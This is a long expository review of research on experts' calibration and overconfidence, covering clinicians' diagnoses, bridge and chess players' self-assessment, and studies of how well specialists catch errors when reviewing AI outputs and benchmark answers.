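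This is good evidence against a large benefit from studying a field, since the same people answered both sets. But it was not a very sensitive test of whether expertise reduces overconfidence. *Do we know what we've learned from listening to the news?* (Schneider and Laurion, 1993) reports that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that people are best calibrated when they get about 80% of questions right. The students were close to that level and well calibrated on both sets, so there was little overconfidence to reduce. Graduate students also have less experience than most professionals.

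Knowledge does seem to improve calibration in people who start with almost none. In another experiment, people judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples. Those who had studied ten labelled samples got 71% right, while those who had studied unlabelled ones got 51% right. The first group was also much better calibrated, but as with experts, this may just reflect its higher score.

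Matching for difficulty is the right way to find out whether experts have special insight into their own knowledge. It matters less to a client with ordinary questions, who benefits from the expert's lower overconfidence whatever its cause. But people often consult experts because a question is hard, and on hard questions that advantage may disappear. Dinerstein suggests that experts may become too confident because they mostly deal with easy problems, which would have left them poorly prepared for the COVID-19 pandemic.

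### Confidence in wrong answers

In 1981, Bradley found a similar pattern of confidence in errors. Glenberg and Epstein describe the experiment, in which undergraduates ranked their knowledge of 12 fields, took a short test on each and rated their confidence in every answer. In the fields they had ranked higher, they did better on the tests but were also more confident in their wrong answers. Glenberg and Epstein concluded that these "experts" were less able or willing to admit ignorance.

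Because Bradley compared the same students across fields, a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain the result. But the students ranked their own knowledge, so the ranking partly measured how expert they felt. In the studies of invented terms, feeling expert increased false claims of knowledge while actual knowledge reduced them. Han and Dunning used titles and degrees instead of self-rankings, although people with a title presumably feel more expert too.

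Non-experts also show this pattern. Schneider and Laurion played 72 journalism students a 14-minute radio news programme, then gave them an unannounced test of 40 multiple-choice questions about it. The students' confidence was a good guide to which answers were right, with an average gamma of about .75. High scorers were more confident, even when they were wrong. Students' average confidence in their right answers correlated at .55 with their average confidence in their wrong ones.

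Schneider and Laurion suggest that students judged each answer by starting from a general sense of how much they remembered from the programme. This resembles the familiarity explanation for readers, except that the sense of knowing came from a single broadcast rather than years of study. Some students may simply have preferred the upper end of the scale, but the researchers thought this less likely because average confidence predicted scores fairly well (r = .67).

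When the students were wrong, their ratings were spread across the low and middle parts of the scale. They did not often choose the lowest rating, even on hard questions. They seemed to have a clear feeling of knowing but a less clear feeling of not knowing.

Comparing confidence in errors also has a weakness, because experts and novices make different errors. Suppose ten of the 100 questions in the earlier example are misleading, and both people get all ten wrong with an average confidence of 85%. The expert makes no other mistakes. The novice also gets 30 ordinary questions wrong, mostly by guessing, with an average confidence of about 72%. His average confidence across all 40 errors is 75%, so the expert looks less aware of her mistakes, although the two were equally confident on the ten questions they both got wrong.

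On the statistics question about p = 0.03, someone who has never heard of a null hypothesis can only guess, while a psychologist may have learned the common but incorrect interpretation as a student and used it for years. The psychologist's wrong answer would then express a belief, and people are more confident in their beliefs than in their guesses. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know," but part of the pattern could arise because expertise removes the errors that people make by guessing. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the confidence of experts and novices who gave the same wrong answer to a question.

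Misleading questions can also make confidence look less useful than it is. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments with two-choice questions. People who chose the right answer to a question tended to be more confident than those who didn't if most people got it right, but less confident if most got it wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about this problem in 1976, using the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Almost anyone would get a poor score for self-knowledge on a test with many questions like that.

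Koriat argues that people will answer most of a representative set of questions correctly, because their beliefs are adapted to the world they live in. Professionals may likewise be right about most of the ordinary questions in their work. But a misconception is most dangerous when the whole field shares it, because the most confident experts may then be the ones who are wrong.

Dinerstein mentions that exams may also contribute to confident errors, because they reward correct answers and often don't penalise wrong ones. Years of such exams could teach people to guess instead of admitting that they don't know. This is a more convincing explanation of why experts attempt questions than of why they are confident afterwards. Han and Dunning's participants could have answered every question and still reported low confidence in their guesses.

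### Academics who estimated their own ignorance

In *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017) tested the saying that the more you learn about a subject, the more you realise you don't know. They ran two surveys of 380 academics and 401 students in Sweden who worked or studied in history, medicine, physics or psychology. In the first survey, participants estimated how much they did not know about various parts of their discipline, out of everything there is to know, including things nobody has discovered yet. In the second, they estimated how much they did know.

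The researchers expected the academics to report more ignorance than the students, but the students reported more. The academics also didn't give a lower estimate than the students of how much was known in their discipline as a whole. These results suggest that expertise doesn't automatically make people feel more ignorant. If it did, experts might be less confident in their wrong answers than novices, and Han and Dunning did not find that. The results don't show that the academics were overconfident, because they surely knew more than first-year students and nobody can check what share of all possible knowledge a person has.

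### Ranges that are too narrow

Professionals often express uncertainty as a range, such as a project cost of between $2 million and $3 million, instead of stating their confidence in a single answer as a percentage. Moore and Healy distinguish excessive precision from two other kinds of overconfidence, overestimating one's score and overestimating one's standing relative to other people. Experts do not necessarily show all three. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research from several disciplines, found that they tend to underestimate their standing relative to others, although few studies have examined this.

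McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared estimates by 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone answered 20 questions about the technology industry and 20 about the university, each with a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value.

The professionals were experts on the industry, and the students were experts on the university. This design controlled for differences between the groups, such as age, and for one set of questions being harder than the other. If expertise had an effect, each group would do better on its own subject than the overall differences between groups and question sets would predict.

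On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' ranges 41%, when both should have contained it 90% of the time. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. On questions that asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates, the rates were 43% for experts and 36% for novices. This difference was significant, but McKenzie and colleagues suspected that it arose because the students did not make their ranges wide enough for the industry questions, which involved very large numbers, averaging over 27 billion.

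The experts did know more, and the middle of their range was closer to the true value on both kinds of question. On the percentage questions, however, they also gave narrower ranges, which largely cancelled out the benefit of being closer. Suppose 30% of the university's students come from San Diego. A technology worker might say 35% to 65%, and a student might say 18% to 28%. The student's estimate is much more useful, but both ranges miss the true value, even though both people said they were 90% sure.

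The experts' ranges were too narrow to be labeled with 90% confidence. Their greater knowledge would have made that label more accurate if they had kept their ranges as wide as the novices', but they used it to give more precise answers instead. A narrow range that is nearly right may still be more useful to a client than a wide one that is certain to contain the answer.

McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management answered questions from their own fields by giving ranges they were meant to be 90% or 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges typically contained it only 40% to 60% of the time. Auditors estimating account balances did much better, with 93% of the true values falling inside their 98% ranges, but the experimenters had first trained them in detail and let them revise their answers.

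The technology workers and students knew their subjects but did not regularly make this kind of estimate. Practice in estimating probabilities may matter more than knowledge of facts, which could be why expert bridge players are well calibrated.

In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict how often novices' and experts' ranges for the percentage questions had contained the true value. The students expected about 48% for novices and about 75% for experts, but the actual figures were 41% and 44%. They correctly predicted that the experts' ranges would be narrower and closer to the truth, but wrongly expected those ranges to contain it much more often.

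## Clinicians and bridge players judging cases in their own field

The technology workers and students who gave ranges that were too narrow were answering from memory. Professionals often have the harder job of reading about a case they have never seen and working out what it means. Like the readers in the comprehension experiments, a clinician with a new patient's file has to draw inferences from a text and decide how far to trust them.

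### One man's life in four instalments

In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people a file on one man in four instalments. The readers were eight practising clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six advanced undergraduates. The first instalment introduced Joseph Kidd in a few sentences as an unmarried 29-year-old veteran who worked in a floral decorating studio. The second covered his childhood, the third his years at school and college, and the fourth his time in the army and afterwards.

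After each instalment, the readers answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, such as how he acted among friends at college. The file did not contain the answers, so the readers had to infer them. Each question had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The readers also rated their confidence in each answer from 20% (a guess) to 100% (certainty).

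| After instalment | Correct answers | Average confidence | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | +7.2 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | +16.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | +17.6 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | +25.0 |

By the end, the average reader expected to be right on about 13 questions but was right on seven. The psychologists did not differ significantly from the students. All but two of the 32 readers finished overconfident, including at least six of the eight psychologists. Professional training clearly had no large benefit, but eight psychologists are too few to rule out a modest one.

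The questions were very hard, and people tend to be overconfident on hard questions. That could explain why confidence was too high, but not why it kept rising, because the questions were the same each time. Answering them four times may explain some of the rise, but the readers were not just repeating their earlier answers. After the last instalment they still changed about eight of their 25 answers on average, and they got no more right than before.

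A bigger limitation is that everyone read about the same man. If Kidd behaved unlike most people with his history, reading more of it would have misled any reader, however skilled.

Later research supports the idea that confidence grows with the amount of information, whether or not the information helps. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviews 77 studies of diagnosis. In one of them, clinicians became more confident after receiving extra patient information that had no diagnostic value. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, a 2026 paper that adapts Oskamp's design to common illnesses, cites Goldberg, who studied clinicians with different amounts of experience and found that neither more information nor more experience reliably brought confidence closer to accuracy.

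### Physicians who did or did not want help

Physicians make diagnoses every day, whereas the questions about Kidd were an unusual task even for a psychologist. In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) tested 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists at three academic medical centres. They wrote two- to four-page synopses of 36 difficult cases, each with a definite correct diagnosis. Every participant read nine synopses and listed possible diagnoses.

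The researchers counted a case as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. They measured confidence by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help with the case at that point. According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), the synopses often left out definitive results, such as biopsies.

Confidence "matched" correctness if a participant was right and did not want help, or was wrong and wanted it. The figures marked "about" follow from the published percentages.

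| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence matched correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Wrong but confident | about 5.5% | about 15% | about 13% |
| Right but unsure | about 16.5% | about 22% | about 23% |
| Kappa | .349 | .227 | .285 |

Much of the students' apparent lead in self-knowledge comes from how often they were wrong. A student who asked for help on every case would have matched 74% of the time without any self-knowledge, while a faculty member who did the same would have matched only 50% of the time. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the cases were beyond the students and that they knew it.

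Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed rate of matches with the rate that would arise by chance, given how often people were right and how often they were confident:

kappa = (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)

Faculty were right on 50% of cases and confident on about 40%, so their confidence would match their correctness by chance on (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 50% of cases. Their kappa is therefore about (0.64 - 0.50) / 0.50 = .28. For the students, chance would produce matches on about 67% of cases. After this correction, the three groups' scores are fairly close, and all are much nearer to 0, the chance level, than to 1. The students score slightly higher than the other groups, so the experiment gives no evidence that years of practice improve physicians' sense of when they are right.

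When faculty were confident enough not to want help, they were right about two times in three, compared with about 63% for students and 59% for residents. But faculty were also confident on about a quarter of the cases they got wrong, while students were confident on only 7% of theirs. If everyone had sought help when they said they would, and the help had always worked, the students would have left fewer errors uncorrected than the faculty, but they would have asked for help on about 85% of their cases.

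All three groups were more often right but unsure than wrong but confident. The scoring rule probably exaggerates this difference. A physician who lists the true diagnosis third, behind two wrong ones, has good reason to want a colleague's opinion, yet the researchers counted her as underconfident. Wanting help is also an imperfect measure of doubt, since a careful physician may consult a colleague even when she is fairly sure.

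### Confidence that hardly falls on hard cases

Friedman and colleagues used only difficult cases. Meyer and colleagues (2013) compared easier cases with harder ones by giving 118 American internists two of each. The physicians received each case in stages, starting with the patient's history and ending with definitive test results. At each stage they gave up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

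The clinicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If a rating of 7.2 means a 72% chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

The physicians' confidence fell by less than two points for every ten-point drop in accuracy, compared with about four points in the laboratory experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed. The physicians were less sensitive to difficulty than people answering general knowledge questions, although the comparison is rough because there were only two hard cases. Nearly everyone missed those two, so the cases may have resembled misleading questions, which make anyone's confidence look poorly matched to their accuracy.

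More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests, which is why misplaced confidence can harm patients. *Bold and Wrong*, an article about the study, reports that physicians generally did not seek more help on the harder cases. But they did ask for more reference materials, so they seem to have noticed some of the difficulty. Meyer and colleagues had no comparison group of novices, so their experiment shows that physicians can be badly overconfident, but not that expertise makes them so.

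Two later studies found similar patterns in other specialties. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* (2022), rheumatologists rated their chance of being right at 61% on average when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it was not. More years of experience did not make them more likely to be right.

*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) used seven cases. On the easiest, 70% of participants were correct and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest, only 35% were correct, but average confidence was still 6.3.

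### Dermatologists, residents and students

Friedman and colleagues' experiment is more than twenty years old, and the most direct update has a different result. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to 67 board-certified dermatologists, dermatology residents and medical students. For each photograph, participants picked one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% (a guess) to 100%, and then decided whether to do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat.

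| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bias, in percentage points | +14.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 |
| Relative accuracy (gamma) | .07 | .23 | .35 |
| Correlation between confidence and the choice to act or do nothing | .09 | .24 | .53 |

Here the students judged their own performance least accurately on every measure. Their confidence was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When a dermatologist's confidence differed between a right answer and a wrong one, it was higher for the right answer about 67 times in 100. Dermatologists and residents did not differ significantly in gamma, so most of the improvement seems to come early in training. But the dermatologists' confidence was more closely related than the residents' to what they decided to do next.

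The test format probably explains part of the contrast with Friedman and colleagues. Lucky guesses lower measured relative accuracy, and the 2026 students could guess among three options, while the 2005 participants had to produce a diagnosis. The 2026 students had also not taken a dermatology course, whereas the 2005 students were near the end of medical school and knew enough medicine to recognise a case that was too hard for them.

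Even the dermatologists could not rely on their confidence to catch every dangerous mistake. The photographs included ten melanomas. In 12.1% of responses to these, across all participants, the participant misdiagnosed the melanoma and recommended doing nothing. Only two dermatologists and two residents diagnosed all ten correctly.

*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* (2025) compared clinicians at four levels of experience. When they were highly confident in a diagnosis, all four groups were right about equally often, between 76% and 80% of the time.

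Aiyer and colleagues found similarly mixed results across the 33 studies that compared confidence with accuracy. Some showed no benefit from experience, while in others experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence. The reviewers propose that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge, while confidence depends more on years of practice and the amount of information gathered. If so, a physician whose knowledge stops growing could become more confident every year without becoming more accurate. But the reviewers did not assess the studies' quality, and most studies used written cases. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

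### Bridge players

Keren reported a much better result for experts in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge* (1987). In this card game, two pairs of players hold an auction, bidding on how many of the 13 tricks they will take. The winning bid becomes the contract, which one player, the declarer, tries to make while the opposing pair tries to defeat it.

After the auction and before the play, Keren asked bridge players to estimate the probability that the declarer would succeed. Experts' estimates closely matched how often declarers succeeded, while amateurs were overconfident.

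Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the task with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 forecasts. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that players considered nearly impossible, though they would have made almost none if the players had been perfectly calibrated. Declarers made only about 75% of the contracts that players considered certain or almost certain.

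The forecasts averaged 68.8%, which the researchers' regression results imply was roughly eight percentage points too high. A player could have done better on this measure by ignoring her cards and always writing down 61%, which would have given her excellent absolute accuracy but no relative accuracy. This shortcut would have been less useful to Oskamp's psychologists, who had no way of knowing how often people were right about Joseph Kidd.

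Declarers made about the same forecasts as the opponents trying to defeat them, so the amateurs' errors did not come mainly from overconfidence in their own play. At two of the tournaments, the researchers paid three randomly chosen players up to about 46 euros each, depending on the accuracy of their forecasts. Accuracy did not improve, which suggests that the errors did not come from carelessness either, though the researchers acknowledge that the prize may have been too small to matter.

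### Whether feedback explains the difference

The usual explanation for the gap between clinicians and expert bridge players is feedback. A bridge player makes many similar judgments in an evening and sees the result of each within minutes. A clinician's cases vary more, and she may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that she may then carry on as if she had been right and become more confident.

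Hospital physicians in *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* (2020) describe looking up former patients' records to find out what happened, but often finding no clear answer. One said that trying to confirm every diagnosis and treatment would be paralysing.

Clinicians can also get little feedback on their most dangerous mistakes. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma orders a biopsy and learns whether she was right. If she confidently dismisses a melanoma as harmless, she orders no biopsy, and she may not learn of the mistake if the patient sees someone else when it grows.

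However, feedback alone does not ensure accurate forecasts. The Warsaw amateurs had also seen the result of every deal they had played, typically 27 in one of these tournaments, and their forecasts were poor.

*Unskilled and optimistic* (Simons, 2013) tested feedback more directly by asking members of a bridge club to predict their results before each session over two months. After each session, they learned how they had done and how accurate their prediction had been. They knew how they compared with the other members and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept expecting to do better than they did. The weaker players overestimated the most. Predicting a session score is different from predicting whether one contract will succeed, and hope for a good evening may have raised the players' predictions. But the results show that people can keep making the same mistake even when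 they have the information to correct it.

Chess players get more precise feedback than almost anyone, because an official rating summarises their results against other rated players. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament players with an average of nearly 19 years of experience. On average, they believed their true ability was 89 points above their rating. A player underrated by 89 points would take about 63% of the points against opponents with the same official rating.

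Some of the overconfident players might have been improving players whose ratings had not caught up. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players judged their strength accurately.

In both games, the strongest players judged themselves most accurately, although weaker players had feedback too. Knowledge of the game could explain this. An expert bridge player knows, for example, that when the opponents hold five cards of a suit, the cards will be split three and two about 68% of the time. She can build a forecast from odds like these, while an amateur has to rely on an impression. Selection could also explain it, because bidding well depends on judging which contracts are likely to succeed, and people who are bad at this may never become experts.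 Keren's comparison can't separate these explanations, because his experts presumably differed from his amateurs in knowledge, practice and talent.

People seem to need both knowledge and feedback to judge themselves well. Physicians know a lot but often lack feedback, amateur card players get plenty of feedback but know less, and neither group judges itself well. The type of feedback may matter too. According to Krawczyk and Wilamowski, bridge players rarely put an explicit number on a contract's chances, so an amateur who sees a contract fail doesn't learn that she should have given it a 70% chance instead of 90%.

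Weather forecasters state their confidence as a number. W. Ernest Cooke, an Australian government astronomer, proposed doing this for every forecast in 1906. In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that forecasters, who had used probabilities daily for years, had very good absolute accuracy, while most other people did not. They thought this experience might be the reason but considered the question unsettled.

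Some evidence suggests that explicit training helps clinicians judge their own accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues cite two studies in which feedback during training brought confidence closer to accuracy. Asking clinicians to reflect on their decisions without further guidance did not have this effect. In another study, clinicians became more accurate and better calibrated when researchers told them to consider alternative diagnoses.

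The comparison between clinicians and bridge players is also flawed because the bridge players judged ordinary deals, while researchers often tested physicians on cases chosen for their difficulty. An internist who rates her confidence at 7 out of 10 may be right about seven in ten of the patients she normally sees, but she would still look badly overconfident on two cases that 94% of her colleagues get wrong. Expert bridge players might look just as overconfident if researchers tested them only on contracts that seem safe but fail because of an unlucky distribution of the cards.

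## Experts checking the output of AI systems

Many specialists now judge conclusions written by AI systems as well as their own. Organisations that ask specialists to approve AI answers usually treat a confident approval as verification. They are assuming that experts catch more errors than other people, feel less sure when they approve something wrong, and act on their doubts.

### Errors that experts catch and miss

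Some of the most direct evidence on whether experts catch errors comes from teaching. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to score 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Participants scored each video on their own before seeing the AI's scores and reasons. They then rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5 and could change their own scores.

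The researchers warned the teachers that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them they had replaced some of its scores with false ones at least two points away from the originals. The teachers caught 44% of these planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest the scale allows. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores.

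Suppose 10 of every 100 AI scores are wrong. At these rates, the teachers would reject four or five of the wrong scores and nine of the correct ones. Of the roughly 87 scores they approved, five or six would be wrong. Their review would lower the error rate from 10% to about 6.5%, which is not enough to treat an approved score as verified.

Some of the missed errors may have been differences of opinion. One researcher set the correct scores, and the teachers' own first scores differed from these by 0.87 points on average. A teacher who had independently given a video the planted score had no reason to object to it.

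The experiment had no novice group, so it can't show whether expertise helped. Dong and colleagues also left out planted errors that people could spot only with outside knowledge of the subject, where a specialist should have the biggest advantage.

A biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, an early stage of cell division. Cells copy their DNA before division begins. The AI detected the error, but all 12 teachers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The teachers had experience in teaching but not necessarily in cell biology, which suggests how much subject knowledge matters when checking such explanations.

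Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied ten scientists and engineers in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. The experts questioned an AI system about papers they had written themselves, and all ten found answers that misinterpreted their work. For example, the system explained a diffractive optic in terms of reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert pointed out that the optic works by diffraction, as its name suggests.

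Only one of the ten reviewers checked the system's citations without being asked. The researchers then gave all ten a checklist of possible errors, and at least five found made-up citation details. Checking a reference takes no special expertise, but a reviewer has to think of doing it. The study had no comparison group, so a second look alone might have helped. The system also used a small, older model that made many mistakes. Reviewers of current models probably see fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot.

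### Fact-checkers who disagree

Some errors are hard to count because experts disagree about what is true. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to look up claims from AI answers about politics and mark each true or false. On a test set of about 300 claims, the specialists' agreement was only .39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

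An alpha of .39 corresponds to two experts agreeing on about 80% of the claims in the test set. Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, and chance agreement was high here because only about 20% of the claims were false. Two experts who each marked a random 20% of the claims as false would agree on 68% of them.

Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly the experts applied the standard, not to different views of the facts. For example, one claim concerned what "most states" openly say about the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Agreement was much higher (.83) when experts classified the sources that AI answers cited. On a separate set of sources, agreement had risen from .74 to .82 after the researchers refined the written guidelines.

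The researchers also had a senior fact-checker review over 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained.

This figure shows that experts can judge a claim true and miss problems that another check finds. It does not mean that experts were wrong 60% of the time, because it covers only one kind of disagreement, combines clear mistakes with ambiguous claims, and leaves out false claims that both the experts and the AI accepted.

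### What novices can and cannot show

None of these studies gave experts and novices the same flawed outputs, which would be the natural comparison. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) provides the closest evidence on novices. It studied journals that 145 first-year software engineering students kept about their use of AI for coursework. The students rated 790 of 962 outputs (82%) "perfect" and found major errors in only five.

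Nobody checked whether the outputs were correct, and many may have been fine, so the "perfect" ratings don't necessarily show uncritical trust. Students also had a reason to choose "perfect", because the journal required them to describe what they did about any flaw they reported.

When the students reported stepping in, they mentioned an error in only 17% of cases. In 74%, the output was unsuitable for the task, for example because it was too generic or did not fit the project. Experts would presumably be better at noticing both kinds of problem, but the teachers' 44% and the students' 82% can't be compared because they measure different things.

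### Audits of questions that experts approved

Audits of AI benchmarks offer a larger test of expert review. One benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 difficult questions. Its reviewers checked questions and answers written by other people, but their task was similar to reviewing an AI's answer. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, the reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. Each question that reached them got one to three reviews in the first round. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

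Many errors got into the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI, and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The benchmark's makers later had experts review a similar set of questions and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%.

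In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the formatting or the worked solution, not the answer. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, about 60% had correct answers and 37% had wrong ones.

Part of the explanation is that "expert-reviewed" did not mean the answers had been verified. As The Decoder notes, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to do a full accuracy check.

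The way the organisers selected questions also made the reviewers' job harder. They kept only questions that AI models got wrong, which favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 questions went on to the reviewers. Suppose that 5% of the attempts, or about 3,500, had a wrong official answer, and that the models were marked wrong on nearly all of these. Then about 27% of the questions sent to the reviewers would already have had a wrong answer. Nobody knows how many wrong answers the reviewers rejected, so the audits don't show what share of the errors they caught.

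Some of the wrong answers also took expertise to write. One question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another decides whether to accept it. The task was to say how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The official answer was "less than always", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues corrected this to "always", because the question was about the method and not the chips. A reviewer who knew about the rounding might have been more easily convinced by the original explanation than one who didn't.

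### Confidence in approvals

Experts' confidence could still be useful even if they miss many errors, as long as they feel less sure about the outputs they wrongly approve. None of these studies asked experts how sure they were of each approval and then checked whether the approval was right. The teachers' agreement ratings come closest.

Dong and colleagues summarised those ratings with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct AI score, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give .5 and perfect discrimination would give 1. The teachers' AUC was .77.

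The AUC is closely related to gamma. When there are no ties:

G = 2 × AUC - 1

An AUC of .77 therefore corresponds to a gamma of .54, or somewhat more if there are ties, which gamma ignores. This is at least twice the .27 typical of readers predicting their own test scores. But the teachers had already scored the videos themselves, and people judge their performance much better after trying to answer a question. Someone who only reads an AI's report has no answer of her own to compare it with. A teacher can also disagree with a score without being sure that it is wrong, so agreement is not the same as confidence.

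Lay people's confidence tracked their accuracy in a simpler task, telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that they were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated it at 7. This is evidence that people can have useful doubts about AI output, although the task didn't require them to follow an argument.

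Using AI may also change how people's confidence relates to the quality of their answers. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants could choose whether to get advice from an AI. Higher confidence was associated with more complete answers among those who declined the advice, but with less complete answers among those who accepted it. Because participants chose for themselves, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

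*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that on one problem, confidence in verification was 80.0% while accuracy was 47.8%. This gap is a large confidence bias, but it doesn't show whether the people who were wrong were also the least sure.

The software students were 0.43 points less confident, on a five-point scale, about outputs in which they saw minor flaws than about outputs they considered perfect. If experts behave the same way, their least confident judgments will often be about outputs they have already criticised. An organisation looking for missed errors therefore needs to know how confidence varies among the approved outputs alone. Low confidence may not identify the mistaken approvals, because experts answering factual questions were about as confident in their wrong answers as nonexperts were in theirs.

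### Rechecking the least confident approvals

Suppose an expert approves 100 AI outputs, 10 of which are flawed. Her employer can afford to have a colleague recheck 20 of the 100, and picks the 20 she was least confident about. The colleague finds every flaw in the outputs he rechecks.

If the expert's confidence is unrelated to whether an output is flawed, the 20 outputs are effectively a random fifth of the total, and he should expect to find two of the ten flaws. If she was less confident about every flawed output than about every sound one, he will find all ten. The table adds two cases in between, which assume that her confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and flawed outputs.

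| How well confidence separates sound from flawed outputs | AUC | Flaws found in 20 rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | .50 | 2 |
| As well as readers typically predict their scores (gamma .27) | .64 | about 3 |
| As well as the teachers' agreement ratings | .77 | about 5 |
| Perfectly | 1.00 | 10 |

The figure of five is probably too high. The teachers' AUC includes errors they rejected outright, but the expert's 100 approvals include no outputs she rejected. The errors she approved are the ones that looked most convincing to her, so her confidence should be less useful for finding them. If she were more confident in the flawed outputs than in the sound ones, as the people who accepted AI advice were, the colleague would find fewer than two flaws and would do better to choose at random.

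Only the expert's relative accuracy matters here. Training that lowered all her ratings equally would not change which 20 outputs the colleague rechecks.

When an expert's confidence is informative, rechecking 20 of her approvals at random finds fewer flaws than rechecking the 20 she was least confident about. But only the random sample can be used to estimate how many of her approvals are wrong. The estimate is rough, since about one random sample in ten would contain no flaws. Repeated samples would still give her some of the feedback that clinicians often lack.

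### Whether experts act on their doubts

Doubting an AI's output helps only if the reviewer acts on the doubt. Dong and colleagues found that the teachers rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. The researchers concluded that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

A teacher who thinks the AI's score is wrong should usually keep her own, so this does not show that the teachers ignored their doubts. On the planted errors, 17% of the revised scores moved toward the false score and away from the correct one, which is about 11 of all 312 scores. The teachers resisted bad advice well, although many of them had not openly disagreed with it.

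The teachers also made some use of the AI's genuine scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw them, measured against reference scores that took the AI's comments into account. The improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when measured against a consensus of the teachers' original scores. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, since the study had no group that rescored the videos without AI.

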